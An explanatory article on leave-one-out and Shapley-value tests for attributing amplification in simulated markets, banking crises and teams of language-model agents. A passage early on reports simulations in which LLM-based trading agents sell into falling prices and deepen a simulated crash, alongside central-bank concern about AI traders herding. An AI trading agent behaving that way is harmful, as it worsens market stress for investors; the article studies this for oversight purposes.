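# Agent-Removal Tests for Attributing Amplification in Multi-Agent Simulations

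## What an agent-removal test measures

Researchers use an agent-removal test to work out which participants in a computer simulation made an outcome worse. They run the simulation, run it again without one participant or a group of participants, and compare the results. They typically use the test after a simulated market crash in which something outside the market started the fall and some traders then sold because prices were falling. The researchers want to know which traders deepened the fall and by how much. The same question comes up when a rumour spreads further than expected through a simulated social network.

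In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) argued that AI trading agents could amplify volatility in times of stress if they respond alike to the same triggers. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which aspects of agent design drive herding. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes this work, Project Logos, as simulated markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. It also reports the Bank's concern that trouble could arise even if each system does what its designers intended, in which case there would be no faulty agent to find.

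### Agents, shocks and amplification

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many decision-makers interact with one another and a shared environment, step by step. In a market simulation, the agents are traders and the environment is the price and the list of open orders. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) cites earlier work that used such a model to test explanations of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour.

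Researchers can't rerun that afternoon without its high-frequency traders, but they can rerun a simulation without them because they wrote every rule in it. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) treats an agent-based model as a fully specified causal system in which the researcher changes one thing, holds everything else fixed (including chance events) and compares the paired runs. The result describes the simulated market and applies to a real one only as far as the model resembles it.

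The suspected amplifier is often a strategy class, meaning all the agents that follow the same kind of rule. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses four: momentum traders, who trade with the trend; contrarians, who buy after deep falls; market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell; and noise traders, who trade at random. The market makers are the main amplification channel in this simulator. Each one withdraws its offers when volatility passes a personal threshold, which leaves fewer offers for the next seller. This mechanism is clear from the rules, but the rules alone are not enough to determine how much of a given crash the market makers account for.

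Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how much a class of trading agents deepened a simulated crash. They simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. An outside seller unloads 220,000 shares in five minutes, which on its own takes the price down 9.2% before it recovers. Wang and Saxena then added agents that trade at rates they had measured for a large language model from DeepSeek, which often sells after a sharp fall once its position is losing money. The average fall was 17.3% with 400 of these agents and 23.7% with 800. The agents deepened the crash but did not start it, since the outside sale and the random noise are the same with and without them. Agents built on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which did not trade on price changes alone, left the fall at 9.2%. The comparison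 is a removal test on a strategy class if the market with 400 agents is treated as the baseline and the market with none as the result of removing them.

The extra 8.1 percentage points are amplification, the part of a system's movement that comes from agents reacting to one another, beyond the outside shock that started it. Economists and physicists have also looked for amplification in real prices. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimates the proportion of price moves that comes from the market's internal dynamics rather than outside news. *Self-referential behaviour, overreaction and conventions in financial markets* gives one mechanism, in which traders learn a correlation from past prices, trade on it, and so strengthen it in later prices. This raises volatility, the size of the price's ups and downs, above the level that real information would justify.

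Runaway feedback is amplification that sustains or enlarges itself without new outside information. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) describes a possible example, in which a wider gap between buying and selling prices makes prices jump more, and the jumps lead the traders who supply offers to cancel them, which widens the gap again. A crash can be greatly amplified without such a loop.

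### The outcome function and its four choices

All these comparisons can use the same notation, in which N is the set of agents under examination and S is any subset of N, called a coalition. The outcome function v(S) is the outcome when the researcher leaves the agents in S unchanged and removes or replaces the rest of N. The outcome is v(N) with all of these agents in place and v(∅) with none of them, where ∅ is the empty set. In Wang and Saxena's crash, if N is the 400 DeepSeek-style agents, v(N) is 17.3% and v(∅) is 9.2%. Because most simulations involve chance, v(S) is normally an average over many runs (50 per setting in this example).

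The value traders trade in every run because the researcher chose not to include them in N. When Wang and Saxena halved the number of value traders, the fall without any language-model agents doubled to 18.4%. If the value traders had been among the agents under examination, their contribution would have been negative, because the crash is worse with fewer of them.

Papers differ on which agents S contains, so readers need to check each paper's definition. *MACIE* (2025), a framework for explaining collective behaviour, uses the convention above, with S as the agents that stay active. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses S for the agents that the researcher has changed, so its empty coalition is the untouched system and its signs are the reverse of those here.

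Two teams can test the same crash and get different but correct answers, because v(S) leaves four choices open. Lu and colleagues, who study teams of language-model agents working on tasks such as coding, list three of them: which coalitions to run, what to put in place of a removed agent, and which outcome to measure. They conclude that an agent's importance is "not a single fixed quantity". The fourth choice is how the other agents respond to the change, which Lu and colleagues do not list separately because their basic set-up reruns the whole system.

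Computing time limits which coalitions a researcher can run, since two agents form four coalitions and twenty form about a million. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) treat every action as a player. Their simulated market has 10 agents and lasts about 27 steps on average, which makes about 270 actions and more than 10^80 possible coalitions, so they run only a sample. A researcher with less computing time might run only the full set and the full set with one player removed.

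Deleting an agent, the most obvious way to remove it, can break the simulation or change more than the researcher intended. Deleting the market makers from Pham and colleagues' market, for example, would eliminate both their panicky withdrawals and the offers they post on calm days. Tang and colleagues instead keep the agent and replace its action with a safe one that experts have chosen. Deletion measures the effect of the agent's presence, while replacing its action measures the effect of its conduct.

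The tests also differ in how they treat the remaining agents. In Wang and Saxena's market, these agents see the new, milder prices and decide again, so some who sold in the original crash may now hold. Tang and colleagues replay the actions they keep as recorded, so an agent that sold because the price was collapsing sells again even if the price is steady in the altered run. The simulated market still responds to the replayed trades.

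The outcome measure is the single number the test attributes to particular agents. It might be the variance of prices, the deepest fall, the frequency of crashes, or, for a rumour, the cascade size (how many agents it reaches). Definitions of a crash also vary. Pham and colleagues start from a fall of more than 3% within five minutes followed by a meaningful recovery, while Wang and Saxena require a fall of at least 5% below the stock's true value within the hour. The choice of measure can reverse the test's conclusion. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), a model of fast and slow traders, higher rates of order cancellation by the fast traders bring more volatility and more flash crashes, but they also speed up the recovery. Those cancellations would therefore appear harmful in a test that counts crashes, but might appear helpful in one that measures how long prices stay depressed.

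Many counterfactual figures from simulations don't involve removing an agent. Pham and colleagues estimate that reducing a measure of leverage would lower their crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. They fitted a regression to 500 finished runs without removing any agent or repeating any run, so the estimate, though useful, is not a value of v(S).

### A market with two agents

Large simulations hide their arithmetic, so it helps to have a model small enough to solve by hand. Let x(t) be the gap between the price and its fundamental value at step t, and let

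x(t+1) = g·x(t) + noise,

where the noise is fresh outside news at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1. The loop gain g is the fraction of the present gap that the agents' combined reactions pass on to the next step. Each agent has its own gain, and g is their sum. A trend follower, who buys because the price is high, has a positive gain. A trader who leans against the gap has a negative one. With no agents g is 0, and each gap is just the latest piece of news.

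The outcome measure here is the long-run variance of the gap. Write V(t) for the variance at step t. Multiplying a quantity by g multiplies its variance by g², and the new noise is independent of the old gap, so the two variances add:

V(t+1) = g²·V(t) + 1.

If g is between −1 and 1, this settles down to a level V that no longer changes from one step to the next. Then V = g²·V + 1, which gives

V = 1/(1 − g²).

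The variance climbs slowly at first and then steeply as the gain approaches 1. It is 1.33 at a gain of 0.5, 5.26 at 0.9, 10.3 at 0.95 and about 50 at 0.99. Below 1 there is amplification, perhaps a lot of it, but every disturbance eventually dies out. At a gain of exactly 1, the formula breaks down because old shocks never fade. Each step adds 1 to the variance, so it grows without limit. Above 1, the shocks themselves grow, which is the simplest form of runaway feedback. With a gain of 1.1, a single shock is 2.6 times its original size after ten steps, even with no further news.

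The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that gains are fixed and additive, and that the outside noise stays the same whoever is trading. The last assumption matters because removing traders could also change the outside input. In a related equation from *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015), a price change equals an amplification coefficient times itself plus an outside input that also scales with the coefficient, so removing traders would change both. The effect of each added agent also doesn't grow in every simulation as more join. In Wang and Saxena's market, the first 200 DeepSeek-style agents deepen the outside crash by 4.6 points and the next 200 by only 3.5, possibly because each agent has just 300 shares to sell.

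Now put two agents in the model: A with a gain of 0.5 and B with a gain of 0.4. Together they make g equal to 0.9, so the variance is 5.26. With neither it is 1. The difference, 4.26, is the amplification to attribute. The full outcome function has only four values:

| Agents in original form | Loop gain g | Variance v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.00 |
| A only | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| B only | 0.4 | 1.19 |
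| A and B | 0.9 | 5.26 |

A alone adds 0.33 and B alone adds 0.19, so most of the 4.26 appears only when both are trading. The table does not show how much of that joint effect to attribute to each agent, even though the market's rules are known and the variances are exact, with no sampling error.

The claim "agent A drove the volatility" is also ambiguous. It could mean that volatility would have been lower without A, or that some rule for dividing the total volatility among agents assigns A a large share. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which looks for the agents behind polarization, cascades and panics, uses the second meaning and explicitly says it does not claim counterfactual causation.

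There are three views on how to attribute the 4.26. Leave-one-out removal, one of the methods Lu and colleagues test, assigns each agent the outcome when all agents are present minus the outcome when only that agent is missing. Shapley attribution, which Tang and colleagues apply to simulated crashes, averages an agent's effect over all the orders in which the agents could have joined, so that the shares add up to the total. On the whole-system view, the 4.26 belongs to A and B in combination and cannot be divided between them. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* similarly calls the avalanche-like character of price moves an emergent property.

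## Removing one agent at a time

In terms of the outcome function, the leave-one-out effect of agent i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

In the two-agent market, the variance is 5.26 with both agents trading and 1.19 with B alone, so A's effect is 4.07. With A alone the variance is 1.33, so B's effect is 3.93.

The best argument for leave-one-out removal is that it measures what people need to know when deciding whether to remove one agent. A regulator considering whether to suspend one firm's trading algorithm wants to know how the market would behave without it if everyone else kept trading, and v(N without i) describes that market. A designer thinking of dropping one agent from a team has the same question. Methods that average over many coalitions also include markets that will never occur, such as one with only a single trend follower, so the researcher has to decide how much weight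 to give those markets, a decision that leave-one-out removal avoids.

Removing one agent at a time also takes little computation, because each agent adds only one setting to simulate. A simulation with 20 agents needs 21 settings, while testing every possible coalition would need about a million. At 50 runs per setting, the totals are 1,050 runs and about 52 million.

Courts use much the same comparison to decide whether one thing caused another. Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employers who allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeats it in a model jury instruction, which gives the example of a collision where one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal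 a turn. Each failure counts as a but-for cause. A but-for cause need not be the only cause or the main one, so the two failures are not shares of the collision that add up to 100%. Jurors have to imagine what would have happened without the factor and answer yes or no, but a researcher can run a simulation without it and measure how much the outcome changes.

### Why the effects add up to more than the total

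The effects of A and B sum to 8.00, although the total amplification is only 4.26, because both effects include the 3.74 that appears only when both agents are trading. Removing A eliminates this joint part and the 0.33 that A adds alone, while removing B eliminates the joint part and the 0.19 that B adds alone.

Both figures are correct. Suspending only A would lower the variance by 4.07, and suspending only B would lower it by 3.93. But these effects aren't shares of the amplification, since A would then be responsible for 96% of it and B for 92%, which add up to more than 100%. The regulator also can't use them to predict what happens if it suspends both agents. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the variance by only another 0.19, which brings the total to the full 4.26.

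The excess can be much larger with more agents. Suppose ten identical agents, each with a gain of 0.09, replace A and B. The loop gain is still 0.9 and the variance still 5.26. Removing any one of them lowers the gain to 0.81 and the variance to 2.91, so each has an effect of 2.36. The ten effects add up to about 23.6, but removing all ten lowers the variance by only 4.26. The sum can also be smaller than the effect of removing all the agents together. If either of two agents would cause a crash without the other, the crash still happens when only one is removed, so each gets an effect of zero.

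### A market with and without its fast traders

The same formula works for a strategy class if the researcher treats the class as one player and removes all its members together. Jacob Leal, Napoletano, Roventini and Fagiolo did this in *Rock around the Clock*, with a simulated market of 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones.

The slow traders place orders at fixed intervals, 20 minutes on average. They switch between following the trend and betting on a return to fundamental value, depending on which has been more profitable. Each fast trader acts only when the latest price change exceeds its own threshold. It then buys or sells with equal probability and bases the order's size on the orders waiting on the other side of the market. It cancels any unfilled part of the order at the end of the session, which represents one minute.

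Jacob Leal and colleagues averaged results over 50 runs of 1,200 sessions with both fast and slow traders, and over 50 runs with slow traders only. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. Runs with the fast traders averaged 8.8 flash crashes and a volatility of 0.020, while runs without them had no flash crashes and a volatility of 0.005. The leave-one-out effect of the fast traders as a class is therefore 8.8 crashes per run and 0.015 of volatility. The standard errors are about 0.6 crashes and 0.001 of volatility, far too small for chance to explain the difference.

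The market still worked without the fast traders, which makes the comparison more believable. If trading had broken down, the absence of crashes would have meant little. The market's returns had the usual statistical features of real ones: past returns did not predict the next, volatile periods came in clusters, and extreme moves were more common than a normal distribution would allow.

A removal test shows that a class of agents matters but not how, so Jacob Leal and colleagues also looked at the orders placed during crashes. They found a wide gap between the best buying and selling prices, together with mostly sell orders from the fast traders and mostly buy orders from the slow traders. The fast traders' large orders widen the gap by using up the offers near the current price.

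The concentration of fast traders on the selling side is more surprising, since each is equally likely to buy or sell. This can happen because only a few are active when recent price changes have been small, and small groups are often lopsided. Four active traders will all choose to sell one time in 16, while forty will do so about once in a trillion. A crash then activates many more fast traders, whose orders split more evenly between buying and selling, which helps the price recover.

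The slow traders are part of this mechanism too. Jacob Leal and colleagues did not run the market with fast traders alone, but that market would probably have had no flash crashes either, because the fast traders depend on price changes and waiting orders that the slow traders supply. If so, removing either class would prevent all 8.8 crashes, and the two effects would sum to 17.6. This market would have had no flash crashes without high-frequency traders, but that doesn't mean the slow traders had no part in them.

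Nor does it follow that banning fast traders is the best policy. In a further experiment, Jacob Leal and colleagues kept the fast traders and made them leave their unfilled orders in the market for longer:

| Fast traders | Volatility | Flash crashes per run | Average duration in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw orders after 1 session | 0.020 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Withdraw orders after 5 sessions | 0.013 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
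| Withdraw orders after 10 sessions | 0.010 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| Withdraw orders after 20 sessions | 0.007 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| Removed | 0.005 | 0 | none |

Slower withdrawal provides most of the benefit of removal, although the remaining crashes last longer. Similarly, in the two-agent market, cutting A's gain by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, lowers the variance from 5.26 to 3.60, about two-fifths of the reduction from removing A altogether. A regulator who would only restrain an agent should therefore test the restraint, since the effect of full removal is a poor guide to its effect. The calculation is the same, except that the agent is restrained instead of removed.

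### Banks that spread losses and banks that absorb them

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they ask how much each bank adds to the risk of a general banking crisis. In *Assessing Banks’ Systemic Risk Contribution* (2015), Zedda and Cannas proposed measuring the banking system's losses with and without a given bank. They split the difference into the loss the bank would expect if it had no links to other banks and the change in the system's losses that comes from its links.

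*Analysis of China Commercial Banks’ Systemic Risk Sustainability through the Leave-One-Out Approach* (Zhang, Wei and Zedda, 2019) applied the method to 25 listed Chinese banks. Each simulation starts with a random loss at every bank, and the losses are correlated because the banks share the same economy. A bank fails if its loss exceeds its capital. It then cannot repay its debts to other banks, so each of them takes a loss in proportion to its interbank lending, and some may fail in turn. The process repeats until no more banks fail. Zhang and colleagues needed about 10 million simulations to collect 100,000 with at least one failure. The banks have no trading strategies and make no decisions once the crisis begins, so all the amplification comes from losses spreading through interbank debts.

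In the two-agent market, the same split shows that nearly all of each agent's effect comes from its connection to the other. This would be useful to a regulator who could weaken that connection without shutting down either agent.

Zedda (2020), in *Analysis of banks' systemic risk contribution and contagion determinants*, found that different features of a bank determine its own risk and the risk from its links, so a fairly safe bank can still be an important channel for spreading losses. A bank's contribution to systemic risk through its links can also be negative, because a bank with enough capital may absorb losses from failing banks without failing itself, which Zedda and Cannas call a barrier effect. Among the Chinese banks, the large state-owned group had a negative contagion contribution from 2013 to 2016, while the joint-stock group, with about 27% of the sample's assets, had a positive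 one in every year studied.

The effect of removing a bank also depends on the size of the crisis. In a larger sample of 116 European banks, *Assessing Banks' Systemic Risk Contribution* reports that some banks act as barriers in small crises but add to the losses in large ones. A regulator worried about severe crises therefore has to simulate severe crises.

Leave-one-out effects generally don't add up to the system's total risk, so Zhang and colleagues rescaled them to make them do so. In the two-agent market, proportional rescaling would give A 2.17 and B 2.09, which do sum to 4.26. This might be a reasonable way to divide a bill between the two firms, but the rescaled numbers can no longer be used to predict the effect of a suspension, since removing A would still reduce the variance by 4.07.

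Some methods with the same name exclude an agent from the data analysis without rerunning a simulation. *Measuring network systemic risk contributions* (Hué, Lucotte and Tokpavi, 2019) uses data on the world's largest banks to find statistical links between them, then excludes one bank and measures how far the proportion of significant links falls. Because the remaining data still come from a world in which the excluded bank was operating, the measure describes that bank's place in the statistical network but doesn't show how the other banks would have fared without it.

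### Agreement with costlier methods

Zedda and Cannas compared their measure with Shapley values on nine French banks and found a high correlation. Lu and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using teams of language-model agents. Each team had four or five specialized workers, all running on GPT-5.4. The tasks were crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research questions and programming. The workers operated independently, shared findings with one another, reported to a coordinator, or both shared findings and reported. The teams were small enough for Lu and colleagues to run every coalition and calculate exactly the measures that need more computation. They used 100 tasks of each kind and three runs per configuration.

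One study compared leave-one-out effects with Shapley values and two variants. The Owen value averages an agent's contribution over only those joining orders in which the members of each predefined group join consecutively. The Myerson value accounts for the communication network by treating agents as working together only if a chain of links within the coalition connects them.

The rank correlation between leave-one-out effects and Shapley values, which would be 1 if both put the agents in the same order, averaged between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on how Lu and colleagues changed the agents. It was highest when they removed agents outright. The Shapley, Owen and Myerson values, which take more computation, agreed more closely with one another, at 0.76 to 1.0. Some of this agreement holds by definition, because Lu and colleagues set up the Owen and Myerson values to equal the Shapley value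 in teams without a coordinator.

Leave-one-out removal works best when one agent is indispensable. In the programming teams, only the Coder can write to the shared solution, so every coalition without it scores zero and any sensible method ranks it first. When Lu and colleagues kept the indispensable agent in every coalition and compared only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average, and it was as low as 0.10 in one office-work team where two agents had the same role. *Agent That Matters*, a separate paper with a similar title, also found leave-one-out removal a reliable substitute for Shapley values in hierarchical teams. It studied MetaGPT, a team of agents with the roles of a software company, where the Product Manager had an effective veto over success. A crash caused by hundreds of similar traders has no obvious counterpart to the Coder or the Product Manager, so the agreement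 might well be weaker there.

Even in these small teams, leave-one-out removal used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than running every coalition. Removing agents from the crafting teams, for example, cost about $213 per run of the experiment instead of $705. The saving was smallest for outright removal, presumably because coalitions missing most of their agents use few tokens anyway.

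Lu and colleagues then used the rankings to change the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and measured success on 200 new tasks of each kind. The success rate, averaged over these steps, was only 0.004 lower with the leave-one-out rankings than with the Shapley rankings, and a typical rate was 0.38. The gap was 0.005 when they repeated the experiment with teams built on other models. These differences are too small to matter much to a designer choosing which agents to change.

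Removing agents according to the rankings did not always improve performance. In the office-work teams, removing the agent whose absence had looked most helpful raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. In the research teams, the same procedure lowered success from the first removal onwards.

The best evidence for matching the test to the action comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had to choose one agent whose instructions they would improve. Testing the improvement itself raised the success rate more than averaging over every coalition did. Shapley values based on removing agents led to a success rate of 44.2%. Leave-one-out effects based on improving the instructions led to 48.0%, at a slightly lower cost. Shapley values based on the same improvement led to 49.1%, at almost five times the cost of the leave-one-out test.

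These results concern task success, and volatility may behave differently. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and a second agent with the same skills may add nothing to it. But in the simple feedback model, each additional trend follower adds more to the variance than the one before. For the ten identical agents described earlier, leave-one-out removal gives each an effect of 2.36, while dividing the amplification equally gives each 0.43. Both methods rank the agents identically, but one figure is more than five times the other, so a high rank correlation would not show how much any one trader had amplified a crash.

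## Sharing the outcome by Shapley values

Removing both agents from the two-agent market, one after the other, lowers the variance by 4.26 in total, whichever leaves first. Sequential removal therefore avoids the double counting in leave-one-out effects. But it attributes nearly all of the reduction to the agent removed first, and there is no reason to put either agent first, since both trade at every step.

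The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over every order, so nobody has to choose one. Researchers usually describe the agents as joining instead of leaving, which gives the same average:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.33 | 3.93 | 4.26 |
| B, then A | 4.07 | 0.19 | 4.26 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.20 | 2.06 | 4.26 |

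The strongest argument for Shapley attribution is that the shares add up to the whole and no order of removal is privileged. A regulator could say that A accounts for 52% of the amplification and B for 48%, and charge the two firms accordingly without charging twice for the same volatility. Shapley values also work when either of two agents would cause a crash without the other, a case where leave-one-out removal shows no effect. Each agent joins first in half of the orders, so each is assigned half of the crash.

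Like rescaled leave-one-out effects, however, these shares don't predict what a suspension would do. Removing A never lowers the variance by 2.20.

Bank regulators have faced the same problem of dividing a shared outcome. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) used Shapley values to divide the expected losses in a banking crisis among 20 large international institutions. *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) later proved that, all else equal, a bank's share grows more than in proportion to its size.

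### The formula and its four axioms

With n agents there are n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. An agent's effect on joining depends only on which agents are already there, so the formula groups the orders by coalition:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the agents in which the members of S, and no other agents, come before i. The second is the change in the outcome when i joins S. With two agents, each coalition has a weight of one half. With three, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other agents have a weight of one third each, and the two coalitions with one other agent have a weight of one sixth each.

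Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable rule among many, but it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the outcome with all the agents and the outcome with none.
- Symmetry: two agents that have the same effect on every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that never changes the outcome, whoever else is present, gets zero.
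- Linearity: if the outcome is a sum or weighted average of several outcomes, each agent's share is the same sum or average of its shares in them.

Shapley himself listed three axioms because his version of efficiency already covered null players, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. Leave-one-out removal satisfies all of them except efficiency, according to a comparison in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*.

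The two-agent market shows why only one division satisfies the axioms. Linearity lets the researcher split the amplification into three parts and divide each one separately. The 0.33 that A adds alone doesn't depend on B, so B is a null player in that part and A gets all of it. B gets all of its own 0.19 for the same reason. The remaining 3.74 appears only when both are trading, so the agents are interchangeable in that part and symmetry gives them 1.87 each. A's share is then 0.33 + 1.87 = 2.20, and B's is 0.19 + 1.87 = 2.06.

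So most of each share comes from splitting the joint part equally, and the split would be equal however much the two gains differed. Someone who thinks the agent with the larger gain should bear more of the joint part has to give up one of the axioms. That isn't irrational, but it leaves the choice to the researcher.

### Estimating the shares from random orders

Twenty agents can join in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so researchers usually estimate the shares from a random sample of them. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009) developed this approach, which has four steps:

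1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. Run the simulation with all of them removed or replaced, and record the outcome.
3. Restore the agents one at a time in that order, rerun the simulation after each, and credit each agent with the change in the outcome when it returned.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each agent's credits.

Each order needs about as many settings as there are agents, so 1,000 orders of 20 agents need about 20,000 settings, compared with 21 for leave-one-out removal. At 50 runs per setting, that is a million runs. Averaging over orders also averages out chance, so the researcher can often use one run per setting, for a total of about 20,000 runs. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

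The estimated shares add up to the correct total even when each share is inaccurate. In the two-agent market, a single random order gives A either 0.33 or 4.07. Both are far from A's Shapley value of 2.20, but in either case A's and B's shares add up to 4.26. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the researcher has sampled enough orders.

### Every action as a player

Tang and colleagues used random orderings to score every action in a simulation. The sum of an agent's scores shows how much it contributed, and the sums for each time step show when the risk built up.

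Tang and colleagues used three simulated worlds. In the economy, 10 agents decide at each step whether to work and how much to consume, for about 34 steps on average. In the market, 10 agents buy, sell or hold ten industry indices, for about 27 steps. In the social network, 20 agents post and react to one another's posts, for about 21 steps. They ran each world with five language models, one each from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

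The outcome in the economy and the market is a volatility index. It is based on a forecast that inflation or the market's return will be the same as at the previous step. Each new value of the index is 94% of the previous value plus 6% of the forecast's latest squared error. The outcome in the social network is polarization, which Tang and colleagues measure as the variance of the agents' beliefs. An extreme event occurs when the index first passes a threshold set by experts. The scores divide up the difference between the index at that moment and its value in a run where every action is a safe substitute.

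For each world and model, Tang and colleagues collected five runs that ended in an extreme event. The scores therefore describe how such events build up in runs where they occur, but not which agents make them more likely. An agent with a high score might have behaved the same way in runs without an extreme event.

With 1,000 random orders and about 270 actions, each market event takes about 270,000 reruns. This is feasible because Tang and colleagues replay the actions they keep instead of using a language model to generate new ones.

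To check the sampling, they shrank the economy and the market to 4 agents and 5 steps, which left only 20 actions, few enough to calculate the scores exactly. They compared the exact and estimated scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. With 10 orders, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the world and the model. With 1,000 orders, it was at least 0.991 in every case. This is good accuracy, although a similarity of 0.99 still allows an overall error of about 14%. The full experiments may well be less accurate, because they use the same number of orders to estimate hundreds of scores, most of them smaller.

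### How concentrated the risk is

Tang and colleagues concluded that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They based this on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents contribute equally and close to 1 when one agent contributes everything. They ignored the signs of the scores, so an agent that strongly reduced the risk also counts as a large contributor. The average coefficients were 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network.

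These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because similar coefficients can come from very different distributions. Among 10 agents, the coefficient is 0.45 if one agent contributes 55% and the other nine contribute 5% each, which would fit the conclusion well. But it is 0.5 if five agents contribute equally and the other five contribute nothing, and half the market is not a small subset. Chance alone also produces some inequality. If each agent's score were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the coefficient would average about 0.38 with 10 agents and 0.40 with 20. Compared with these averages, the economy shows real concentration, the market shows a little, and the social network shows none.

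Individual cases can be more informative than the coefficient. In one market event, a high-scoring agent was told to invest for the short term and a low-scoring agent for the long term. This suggests testing a strategy class by changing the instructions of all the short-term investors and rerunning the market.

The timing of the risk differed more clearly between the worlds. Tang and colleagues added up the scores step by step until the total reached 90% of the threshold. This happened with 46% to 79% of the run left in the economy, depending on the model, but with less than 2% left in the social network. The most damaging decisions in the economy therefore came long before the index showed any warning, which matters to anyone who plans to intervene only when volatility is high.

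### Checking the scores by deleting actions

If the scores are right, replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones should lower the risk. Tang and colleagues replaced the top 3 and then the top 10, and compared the results with those from four other ways of choosing actions. One chose actions at random, and two used a language model to read the record of the run and score each action.

They named the fourth method after AgenTracer, a system that trains a neural network to find the decisive error in a failed run. But they did not use the trained network. They put leave-one-out removal of single actions in its place. The comparison is therefore between Shapley attribution and leave-one-out removal, on the same events and with the same substitutes. The average fall in risk across the five models was as follows, with a minus sign where the risk rose:

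| World | Actions replaced | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | 19.6% | −5.5% | −21.5% |
| Economy | 10 | 36.8% | 14.1% | 4.5% |
| Market | 3 | 38.5% | 33.8% | 0.5% |
| Market | 10 | 60.2% | 42.6% | 1.7% |
| Social network | 3 | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Social network | 10 | 21.8% | 22.1% | 6.9% |

Shapley attribution did better than leave-one-out removal in 24 of 30 comparisons, and its advantage was large in the economy and in the market with 10 replacements. Leave-one-out removal did better twice in the market and four times in the social network, where it was slightly ahead on average. Five of these six cases used 3 replacements. Having few replacements favors leave-one-out removal because its score is exactly the fall in risk from replacing one action, so no method could beat it at choosing a single action to replace. It becomes less reliable as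 the number of replacements grows and the actions' joint effects matter more.

With 3 replacements, the market results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, although the results with 10 replacements differ. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, so these figures may be unreliable.

In one case, the economy with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions with the highest Shapley scores raised the risk by 32%, and replacing the top ten lowered it by only 1%. The other methods did worse, and replacing three random actions raised the risk by 86%. An action can increase the risk on average over all coalitions but reduce it in the combination that actually occurred. A safe replacement may also raise the measured risk, because the index measures sudden changes in inflation and one agent's switch to standard behaviour could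 cause such a change.

The deletion check is not very independent of the scores. Tang and colleagues used the same safe actions, the same replay and the same index for both. In the notation used here, if D is the set of replaced actions, the check measures

[ v(N) − v(N without D) ] / v(N),

which uses the same function v that the scores average. A good result shows that the scores are a useful summary of v. It can't show that v describes what would have happened if the agents had really behaved differently. If the safe action is a poor choice, or if the other agents would have changed their behaviour, the same error affects both the scores and the check.

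This also gives Shapley attribution and leave-one-out removal an advantage over the two methods that rely on a language model's reading of the record, since those two never use v. The poor results of those two methods are still believable. They did about as badly as random choice in the market, and Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different test. They asked language models to predict how a team would perform without some of its agents, then ran the reduced team. In the crafting game, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the models expected the team to succeed when it failed.

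A more independent check would use a different safe action, let the remaining agents decide again, or apply the scores to new runs. For example, a researcher could give new instructions to the highest-scoring agents and see whether extreme events become rarer in runs that weren't used to compute the scores.

Leave-one-out removal needs about 270 reruns for a market event, a thousandth of what Tang and colleagues used for Shapley values. A researcher who only wants to find ten actions to replace could instead replace the most harmful action, retest all the others, and repeat, which would take about 2,700 reruns. The extra reruns for Shapley values are easier to justify when the purpose is to divide up the whole event.

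### Strategy classes as players

A regulator is often more interested in trend followers or market makers as a class than in any single trader. As with leave-one-out removal, the simplest approach is to treat each class as one player, which gives the group Shapley value. Pham and colleagues' Bitcoin market has four classes, which form only 16 coalitions, so a researcher could calculate the shares without sampling the orders in which classes join. At 50 runs per coalition, this would take 800.

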